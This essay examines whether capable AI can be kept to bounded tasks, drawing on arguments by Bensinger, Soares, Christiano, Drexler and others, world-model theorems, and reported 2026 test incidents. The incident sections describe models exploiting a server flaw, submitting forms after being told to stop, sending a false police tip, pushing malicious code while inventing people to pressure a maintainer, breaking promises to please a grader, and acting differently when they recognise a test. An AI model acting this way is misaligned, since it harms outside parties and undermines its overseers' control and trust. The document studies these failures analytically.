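Bensinger argues that research requires a system to steer at least its own thinking towards an outcome, and that this makes it much harder to stop the system from being strategic about outside events too. A system working out how to build a living cell, for example, can't consider every fact it knows. It has to concentrate on the few questions that bear on the problem, drop lines of thought that lead nowhere, and choose experiments for what they might reveal.

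But a Go program also searches very selectively, and it doesn't try to distract its opponent. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), also by Bensinger, notes that AlphaGo considers only board positions, while a system doing physical science has to consider states of the physical world. That world includes the system's own hardware and the people who can switch it off.

In this argument, having a goal only requires that a system's outputs depend on what they will lead to. The system doesn't have to be conscious, have a model of itself, or keep one stable goal. The goal could even arise from several systems working together while people carry messages between them.

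Suppose the system expects its best procedure to work 90% of the time. A second laboratory would raise that figure, and so would preventing interruptions. Both would also help if the job were to cure a disease or design a bridge. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, meaning that most final goals give a system reasons to survive, keep its goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that the incentives for self-improvement are more complicated, but the other incentives would be enough to cause trouble.

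MIRI also makes the point without mentioning goals. Its argument considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter ones more likely, given only that the plan would succeed in producing fast brain emulations. Carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that reliably achieve something so hard also gather resources and remove threats. How much this matters depends on how closely a trained system's plans resemble random ones. MIRI thought they would be more like random plans than like the plans of brilliant people, even if the system had learned by imitating people, because a system can predict something without resembling it. This is more plausible for a job that requires steps no person has thought of than for familiar work, where a model can borrow human methods.

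Developers could train the system to stop thinking whenever it approached a dangerous topic, such as its operators. Bensinger expects this to either fail or cripple the system, because topics overlap. A strawberry-making system needs to know who delivers its chemicals, and much of what biologists know about cells comes from studying human cells. A system under pressure to get results also tends to find the nearest line of thought that the rule doesn't block. Limiting how hard the system tries raises the same problems as satisficers, and training it to want to stay mild gives it a goal that conflicts with efficiency.

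The system's builders also could not easily check whether it was keeping to the task. In his exchange with Wentworth, Bensinger suggested a system that attends only to a few cubic feet of space. But in 2023 MIRI said that nobody knew how to look inside a system that was developing nanotechnology and verify that it was thinking only about one room, or planning only so far ahead.

### Do capable planners want things?

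In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argues that being good at long projects and having wants are more or less the same fact. He uses "wants" to describe how a system behaves, whatever is happening inside it. People would start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it emptied out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. A long laboratory project runs into contaminated samples, late deliveries and results that make no sense, and a system that changed direction each time would never finish. Training for such projects therefore favours systems that keep finding ways round obstacles, and an operator trying to switch the system off is also an obstacle to finishing the project.

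Soares adds that the system's target might differ from the one people trained it to pursue. Early humans behaved as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but the invention of birth control showed that they had been pursuing food, company and other things that used to go along with having descendants. Similarly, a system trained on laboratory work might pursue some mix of things that usually accompanied success in training.

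Christiano objected that this confuses two kinds of wanting. If someone asks a language model how to achieve something and it suggests ways around each obstacle, it wants that thing in Soares's sense, but the user can change what it wants by changing the prompt. He thought the danger comes from systems whose aims people can't control or test for. He also thought that a system that earns high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something correlated with it, and that this tendency increases with competence. But he didn't think the tendency had much to do with long projects.

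A later review on the essay's page adds that an AI might want to finish a project but want even more to act with integrity, as people sometimes do. Soares's argument doesn't rule this out. But developers would then have to instill both desires, and training the system to succeed would naturally produce only the desire to finish.

### Reasoning that nobody designed

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantiliser, described how a system with a well-chosen goal could contain reasoning aimed at something else. *Top-level reasoning* is reasoning a system does in ways its designers understand, such as running a known search algorithm. *Subsystem reasoning* is any reasoning this produces that the designers don't understand at that level. AlphaGo's designers understood its tree search and training procedure, but not how its trained network judged a position.

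Suppose designers have a computer generate millions of programs, test them on simulated laboratory work, and keep and combine the ones that copy strawberries best. The top-level goal is narrow and correctly stated. After enough rounds, the best programs may be planners that predict the consequences of their actions. One might aim to make accurate copies. Another might aim to keep itself running, and make accurate copies only because the computer deletes programs that don't. Both would get the same score, so the designers could end up with the second planner even though they selected only for accurate copies.

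A satisficing broom's excessive measuring routine is easier to fix than a problem in a planner nobody wrote, because someone wrote the routine and can read it to see what it is for.

Taylor used this distinction to explain why MIRI was worried. The first systems able to do a pivotal task would be good at choosing actions by their consequences. Because developers didn't know how to design such reasoning, it would arise in subsystems, with an effectively random goal.

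Taylor thought a task AI would make this easier in some respects. If the job is small enough, the subsystems may never become capable enough to develop their own planners, and the designers need to understand fewer aspects of good reasoning. But they still have to direct the top-level reasoning at the right objective. Pivotal tasks probably also require a great deal of planning, which either people or the AI must do. People could do the planning and use AI only as a tool, but she expected this to take a lot of human labour and work less well than letting the AI plan.

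She also noted that parts of MIRI's case rested on intuitions that were hard to argue for. Most of AlphaGo's performance came from methods its designers understood, and later systems might have continued that way, but language models didn't. Their developers understand the training algorithm, but the reasoning happens in a network that nobody wrote. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore compares developers to natural selection rather than to engineers. MIRI seems to have been right about where the reasoning would happen, but this doesn't show that the reasoning comes with a random goal.

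### Superhuman ability as a set of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that very capable AI does not have to be a general agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. For the strawberry, one service might suggest laboratory procedures, several others might check them for faults, and another might schedule the equipment, while people choose among the results. A further service would build new services as people needed them. Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could, at a superhuman level, without any of them pursuing an aim of its own in the world.

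Drexler accepts instrumental convergence for goals that concern the long-term future. But a system that translates a sentence gains nothing by acquiring more computers or protecting itself, however intelligent it is. He also sees no need to keep it ignorant. A really good translator would need to know about chemistry, history and human motives, but its job would still be only to translate text.

Drexler also thinks that strong optimisation can make such systems safer. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers have removed everything that doesn't make it faster. Similarly, developers can penalise a system during training for the computation it uses. A cell-design service that uses a tenth of its computation to model events outside the laboratory, without improving its designs, will then score worse than one that doesn't. After enough of this training, Drexler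 writes, the components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

For a system to keep to its task, its objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and must penalise resource use and side effects. A narrow goal alone isn't enough. Drexler cites Marvin Minsky's observation that a system trying to play the best possible chess could use all the computers on Earth. Training also removes only the thinking that doesn't improve the score enough to justify the computation it uses. If guessing what the graders will accept does improve the score enough, stronger optimisation will make the system better at guessing. And if developers train one large model on thousands of different jobs, very little thinking is irrelevant to all of them.

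In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Drexler argues that people expect intelligent systems to have survival drives because every intelligent animal had ancestors that survived, but that training instead adjusts a network to do its tasks well. He also argues that the burden of proof is on the pessimists, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only one type of design that doesn't. But Bensinger claims only that danger is a strong default, so a single safe design would not refute the general argument. It might still be enough for a careful team building a pivotal tool with a long lead over its rivals.

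### The pressure to build a general agent

Drexler concedes that somebody will probably build general agents unless people actively prevent it, and that no clear line separates such agents from safe services. His example is a system with internet access, trained to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between developers amounts to natural selection and will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development looks more like the breeding of domestic animals. Boudry (2026) writes in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* that human designers decide which systems get to "reproduce", and that they choose friendly, obedient ones. Drexler makes the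 same comparison and worries more about systems that become harmfully good at pleasing people. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that competition must produce the drives Hendrycks describes. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, so a trait that shows only when nobody is watching could survive.

The work itself may also favour a single agent. Soares has pointed out that a chess program can't write down all its moves before a game, because it would need a reply to everything its opponent might do. It has to keep running and respond to each new position. Scientific research is even less predictable, since a surprising result can change which questions are worth asking. A planning service for such work would also have to keep running and update its plan as results come in.

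One reader of Soares's essay replied that people could ask a system for the best next action at each step. To train it for a six-month project, they could rate each hour of its work by how useful it looked. This is close to MONA and has the same drawback, which is that the system learns to take only steps whose purpose people can see. If people approve steps they don't understand, a chain of bounded services could still carry out a dangerous plan. Drexler acknowledges that agent-like behaviour might emerge from interactions between services, and says this needs more study.

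### What a capable agent has to know

A system might also keep to its task because it knows too little to do anything else. Yudkowsky's behaviourist genie, for example, would know very little about human minds. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that there are limits to how ignorant a capable general agent can be.

Their "world model" is a set of estimates of the probability that each action, taken in each state of the world, leads to each other state. The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as "pick the strawberry, then put it on the plate", and the *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the largest number of steps it can involve. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can see which actions it chooses for different goals can then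 work out each probability *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose *P* is the chance that a robot's grip bruises a strawberry. The robot succeeds if it presses the left button and then bruises at most 30 of the next 100 strawberries, or if it presses the right button and then bruises more than 30. A competent robot presses the button for whichever outcome is more likely. By repeating this with numbers other than 30, the experimenter can estimate *P* from the number at which the robot switches buttons.

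For *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible at depth 10,001 must contain a model accurate to about 0.02. The result doesn't depend on how the agent was trained, so a system trained with MONA would need a world model too if it could achieve a suitable range of long goals.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment from the agents' choices. The model's average error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

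The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, fixed probabilities and nothing hidden from the agent. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes anything irreversible, such as breaking a vase. The bound is also loose for rare events. At depth 101, with a failure rate of 10%, the error for an event with a one in 10,000 chance can be 15 times that probability. A competent agent may therefore know very little about the rare accidents its operators most want it to avoid.

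The result is different for shallow goals, which an agent must achieve with its next action. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at every such goal and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. It may need to know which of two levers is more likely to release a strawberry, but not how often either one works. So a service could be capable without a detailed world model, as long as it only has to choose a single step.

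*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything, provided that their failure rate is below one half. But the goals must describe the real state of the world. An agent whose goals describe only what it observes may not need to know the world behind its observations. For example, a robot that only has to make its camera show a strawberry might need to know less about strawberries.

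Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, start from the fact that real agents are better at some things than others. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit for goals of every depth, because small weaknesses compound. If an agent is 1% worse than the best possible agent at some step, it is less than 1% as likely as that agent to achieve a goal that needs the step 500 times. An imperfect agent can still be excellent at particular goals, and for those it needs an accurate model only of the parts of the world they depend on. A strawberry system could therefore know its bench very well and the outside world badly. Lu and colleagues give a procedure for certifying such local knowledge, but using it requires already knowing the true probability.

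*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) similarly describes the world models of current language-model agents as fragmented across prompts, network weights, stored data and tools. A small task may need only a few of these fragments, but developing brain emulation would presumably need many.

A system's world model doesn't determine its goals, just as a courier and a burglar can both know a city's streets. A planner works out what to do from a goal and a world model. Richens and colleagues instead work out the model from a goal and the agent's actions, so they take the goal as given. Their agent is an ideal task AI that pursues whatever goal it receives, and the proof doesn't cover what it would do without one. They also stress that the proof doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

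The theorem makes ignorance a less promising way to confine a general agent. An accurate world model is useful for almost any goal, including one the system picked up by accident in training. But this doesn't weaken Drexler's argument, which never relied on his services being ignorant.

### What would count as evidence?

Drexler rejects the premise that very hard work requires a system with long-term aims of its own. It would count against his view if bounded services kept making plans beyond their tasks even when training penalized them for the computation, or if developers repeatedly found that difficult research succeeded only when they gave a single agent control of the whole project.

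Christiano rejects the inference that an AI skilled at long projects will have aims that people can't control. He would be wrong if systems pursued the same unrequested aim across different prompts, and did so more as they became able to manage longer projects, even when training didn't reward results more strongly. He complained that Soares's theory made too few predictions of this kind.

Bensinger and Soares reject the idea that a system can become good enough at science for a pivotal task while its planning stays safely within the task by default. It would count against their view if systems did original research for months, got past unexpected obstacles, and still left spare computers and the off switch alone when interfering with them would help the research succeed. Good behaviour from the systems of 2023 was weak evidence, because they were poor at long projects. Good behaviour becomes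 stronger evidence as systems improve, unless they behave well only because they recognise a test.

Taylor's worry would lessen if people could find where a system does its planning and tell what goal the planning serves. Finding a world model in the system wouldn't settle the disagreement, since both sides can expect a capable system to have one.

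## How do current systems behave when given limited tasks?

Soares expected systems trained for hard projects to keep finding ways around obstacles, including those people had put there on purpose. By 2026 companies were giving AI agents long jobs on live computers with little supervision, so researchers could compare such predictions with what the agents did. The agents usually stayed within the limits they were given. When they didn't, it was often because the approved way of finishing the job had failed.

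### Working round a restriction

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, both in tests of the models and in the company's own work. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the report listed four types of behaviour, including using software flaws to run commands, submitting forms that the model should have left alone, and bypassing restrictions on public data.

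Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish the task as given. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives these examples, among others:

| Model | Job | Limit or obstacle | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Calculations with a university's public analysis tool | The tool returned an error | Used a flaw in a script to run commands on the university's server, and finished the calculations |
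| An unreleased research model | Filling in a practice copy of a government form | The copy failed to load, or the model closed it | Submitted the real form |
| Haiku 4.5 | Filling in a form | An order to stop before the final submission | Submitted the form several times |
| Mythos 5 | Getting data from a local government's property map | The data was available only for a fee | Found working access tokens and queried the server directly |
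| Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others | Fetching web pages | A length limit on some of the fetching tools | Used free link shorteners |
| Haiku 4.5 | Example tasks on randomly chosen web pages | A ban on steps such as logging in or sharing personal information | Sent the police a false tip about a homicide |

In the university case, the model pursued its assigned goal and produced the calculations, but confinement failed because it entered someone else's server to finish the job. A person doing the same work would have known, without an explicit rule, that a broken tool didn't give them permission to break into the machine behind it.

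The police tip is closer to a specification failure. The instructions ruled out several risky steps but didn't mention submitting forms, the kind of omission that designers of impact penalties fear in their own lists. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a certain street, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thought the model was inventing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic found it more than two months later.

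Haiku submitted repeatedly despite a clear order to stop. It expected another confirmation page, and it seems to have been trying to obey but misjudged which step was the last. Confining a system to a limited task can therefore also fail through an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects. The behaviour occurred on routine tasks as well as in hacking tests, though a list of incidents can't show how common it is. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which improves confinement but doesn't change what the models try to do.

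### An attack that continued after a warning

A more serious case came to light on 28 July 2026, when security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had been running a routine test of hacking ability, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off.

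The agents had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian news report, attributes 17 of them to agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed at the task, then submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

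Poor specification seems to explain some of this behaviour. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers also hadn't told the agents not to manipulate people, because AISI hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Poor specification is a weaker explanation for the behaviour of OpenAI's agent. OpenAI said that in both of its actions, the agent reached the internet by routes that its prompt had forbidden.

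AISI later tested whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood its situation, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, although the model often agreed, when asked, that the attack would do harm.

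So missing information about the target can't explain the behaviour. Barnett had been impressed that language models could state openly what was good or bad. Mythos 5 could do so here, but its judgement didn't guide its actions. It failed to adopt the goal, or at least the part that concerns other people. But the edit supplied a fact, not an order, so the result doesn't show whether an explicit ban would have worked better.

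AISI also found what it called motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified the attack by wrongly concluding that a real target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Spending much of its training in simulations might incline a model toward this mistake without any motive, but that wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 kept making it after reading that the target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned this way more often than less capable Claude models did.

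Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the original transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The 83% applies only once an agent had already reached that point. Over the original test as a whole, AISI found unsanctioned actions of any kind in about 8% of runs. Still, the models differed enough to show that the situation alone didn't determine what happened.

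### Pursuing the task or the score?

A model that breaks a rule to finish a job may care about the job, or only about the score that finishing usually earns. Ordinary training can't easily separate these aims because both usually earn the same reward. Similarly, if a person presses a reward button whenever a system gets strawberries, the system could learn either to get strawberries or to get the person to press the button. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by changing what a model believed about how it would be scored.

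The researchers generated thousands of imitation documents, such as news articles, style guides and staff memos. One set described a world in which the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's answers during training, gives higher scores to one way of writing a program while users prefer the opposite. The other set reversed this. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

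For a habit such as using double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader for, users against) − *R*(grader against, users for)

where *R* is how often the copy with those beliefs shows the habit. Suppose a copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs when it believes that the grader likes them and users don't, and the other copy does so in 30% when the preferences are reversed. The gap is then 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that cared only about users would have a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues mostly reported the gap in log-odds, which makes it easier to compare rare habits with common ones.

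Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and choose what the testers seem to want. The documents also had to describe someone whose preferences conflicted with the grader's, because when they described only one party's taste, models tended to assume that the others shared it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, except with the version trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

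Højmark and colleagues then examined four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law as training went on. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so training hadn't just made it quicker to act on anything it read. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some of the other sets.

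Another experiment was closer to the problem of a limited task. An agent had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its programming job. This time the documents set a grader that wanted finished tasks against leaders who wanted honesty, or the other way round. The agents broke the promise this often:

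| Snapshot of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail it if it stopped, made the promise, and then used the tool. The limit was explicit and the model understood it, but whether it kept to the limit depended mostly on what it believed would score well. The 9% rate is less reassuring than it looks, since it might rise again as soon as the model's beliefs about the grader changed. Before reading any of the documents, the late snapshot broke the promise about as often as the copy in the 87% column.

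The experiments cover one training run and mostly short tasks. Because the snapshots had no safety training, the results are also weak evidence about the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied this method to published snapshots of another model, the open model Olmo 3, from before and after similar training, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had needed many adjustments to get reliable results, and had warned that a null result on a new model might reflect the set-up. The Olmo result is still a reason not to assume that every model trained by reward ends up like the late o3 snapshot.

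### What varied training teaches

Christiano thought that a system earning high reward in many settings was particularly likely to want reward itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for this kind of claim. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

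This might happen because variety limits how often a narrow trick can earn reward. Suppose a model makes a thousand attempts during training. If they all concern one job, a trick that works only on that job can earn reward a thousand times. If they are spread evenly over a hundred jobs, the trick can earn reward only ten times, while working out what the grader rewards can still help in all thousand attempts. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if the jobs are varied enough. On a log-log plot of starting rarity against variety, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't.

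If this is right, safety is a reason to train a system on a narrow range of work. A strawberry machine that had only handled strawberries would be less likely to learn about graders in general. But a system able to develop brain emulation would probably need training on many kinds of problems, and according to the framework, reward-seeking is likely to spread under that kind of training.

Bad behavior that a model learns in training may also appear only in certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. This model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated enthusiastically on tests. Yet it was no worse than the regular model on safety tests that had nothing to do with hacking, benchmarks or grading.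 It refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet, but the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

This is reassuring for ordinary conversations but less so for a pivotal task, because a hard technical job with a checkable result looks a lot like a graded test.

The experiment also suggests an explanation of the July incident that differs from Soares's. Many of the automatically graded tasks used in training seem to have been faulty or impossible, so they mainly rewarded attempts to cheat. AISI's tasks also had no apparent solution, so Mythos 5 may have been doing what faulty training had taught it to do with impossible tasks. Developers can repair faulty training. Soares, by contrast, claims that training for long, difficult projects would produce relentless systems even if every task were sound.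 The incident fits both explanations, but replays with models trained only on sound tasks could help to distinguish them.

### How often do models stay within bounds?

Published rates of misbehaviour differ enormously, mainly because they count different things. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that automatic monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single outputs) and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

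The rates were much higher in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In programming tasks where the testers had written the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. In the benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks described earlier, agents took unauthorised actions in about 15% of runs. An agent may produce many completions in one run, so the rates per completion and per run aren't directly comparable.

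Anthropic also searched its records for models that had reached the open internet during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents, all in evaluations built by one outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a misleadingly low rate, because very few of those transcripts can have given a model the same opportunity. A more useful figure would be how often models held back when they had it.

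Newer Claude models have behaved better. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulated copy of one of these incidents, and both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates Anthropic called concerning. Each time, they first correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world. Newer Claude models also attacked less in AISI's replays of the July incident, and more often said they were being tested.

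Not every result follows this trend. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It also found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In separate tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI warned that it couldn't rule out models behaving differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

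### From today's jobs to a pivotal task

None of these models could carry out a pivotal task, and nobody designed them as task AIs. In several incidents, the testers had removed safeguards that the released products have. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the conduct in the AISI test immediately. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what training tends to produce than of what a careful team could build.

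Most of these failures happened while a model was still working on its task. They show little sign of a model seeking power for later use or continuing after the task was done. This fits only part of Bensinger's argument. Mythos 5 treated a software maintainer as an obstacle, as he expected a goal-directed system to treat people who stood in its way, but it didn't need a long-term aim of its own to do that. For someone hoping to build a pivotal tool, getting the system to stop when it finishes may be easier than keeping it from doing other things along the way.

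A pivotal task would recreate the conditions in which these models did worst. Known methods would mostly fail, since otherwise people would already have done the job. The operators also couldn't list every server, institution and person the system should leave alone, so much would depend on limits nobody had written down.

Such a task would also be long, so a breach rate that seems tiny for one completion can be far too high for the whole project. Suppose a system gets round a restriction in one completion out of 10,000, and each completion carries the same independent risk. The chance of at least one breach is about 10% in a job of 1,000 completions and over 99.99% in a job of 100,000. Real breaches aren't independent, because they cluster where a job becomes difficult, and most would be as harmless as a shortened link.

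A system's behaviour can also deteriorate during a job. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models simple simulated tasks with a goal like the broom's, such as keeping a quantity at a set level. Some trials went well to the end, but in others the models managed the level for a while and then began pushing it up without limit. When they had several goals to balance, they tended to maximise just one. Once this began, they usually didn't recover. The models evidently understood the bounded goal, since they had been following it, so a short test would have missed the problem. These were artificial tasks and older models. The slide into maximising may have come from repeating a pattern in their own earlier outputs more than from any settled aim, but either cause would be a problem for the operators of a long project.

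Operators could rehearse most pivotal tasks only in simulation. If the system behaved well because it recognised the simulation, they would learn little about how it would behave in the real task. If it behaved badly and said that nothing was real, it might behave just as badly when people could get hurt. Mythos 5, for example, took no more care when AISI told it that its target was a real person.

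## Which tasks can be specified well, and would any of them be pivotal?

Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning a task that an AI could do while too weak to be dangerous and that would still stop any other AI from destroying the world a year later. Such a task would remove the need to take these risks with a powerful system, but he says nobody has found one. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, quotes this claim in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and agrees with it.

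Yudkowsky argues that preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI takes a great deal of power, and that a system with that much power is safe only if somebody has made it safe. The task must also be one that people can't already do, or they would have no reason to wait for AI. The people running the other projects don't want to stop, and they are about as capable as those who want to stop them, so the AI would have to work out something that its users couldn't.

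This argument treats power as a single quantity, but a chess program can beat every human player and be harmless in every other domain. A weak pivotal act might exist if some narrow task that is beyond human ability but easy to check mattered enough. Yudkowsky doubts that skills stay narrow, since a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. How far skills generalize depends on the task, so it helps to ask how fully people can specify success at each candidate task and how much success would change.

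### Proofs and verified software

The most complete specifications are in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person states a theorem in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proposed proof against fixed rules. Unless the kernel has a bug, any theorem whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof, so an AI can't pass the check with a fake proof.

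On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that only proves theorems. Its operators seal a very intelligent AI in a box and give it a statement in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The AI may output only a proposed proof, and the operators learn only whether a simple checker accepted it. Since they never read anything the AI wrote, it can't persuade them of anything. But it's hard to decide what to ask, because nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world.

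AI systems have since become very good at proofs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof, formalised in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch. These results do not stop the next AI from being dangerous.

Proving theorems about software is more promising. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Such work used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

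The proofs guarantee less than full security. For one of the libraries, which is for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could never check every such input. But the proof doesn't cover longer inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program without memory errors can still give wrong answers.

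People also have to choose the right property to prove. A specification for a program that sorts a list has to require that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. Two requirements are enough for sorting, but a web browser would need many more, and some of them, such as not helping a site deceive its visitors, have no obvious formal version.

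Verified software seems to resist attack. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann describes a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. If most important software were this secure, an escaped AI could seize far fewer computers. However, people could still train dangerous systems, and an AI could still deceive or bribe someone with legitimate access.

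The skill involved is also broader than it looks. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give a user powers they shouldn't have. That list would also be useful to an attacker. A system good enough to secure the world's software would probably be good enough to break into it, so it would be safe only while its operators controlled what it did with its discoveries.

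### Proofs about the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending such proofs from programs to an AI's effects on the world. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, perhaps with some minimum probability.

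For a power grid, the world model might cover electricity flow, weather and household demand. The specification might limit how much the AI can raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing, the baseline several impact penalties use.

It is often hopeless to prove such a thing directly about a neural network. Ammann describes an alternative, which is to have an AI search for a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, *V*, which gives every state of a system a number. Suppose that *V* is zero in the desired state and positive everywhere else, and that

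*V*(next state) < *V*(current state)

whenever the system isn't yet in the desired state. Under mild conditions, the system must then settle where it should. For a ball rolling in a bowl, *V* can be the ball's total energy, which friction keeps draining until the ball rests at the bottom. The AI does the hard work of finding *V*, and a small trusted program only has to check the conditions.

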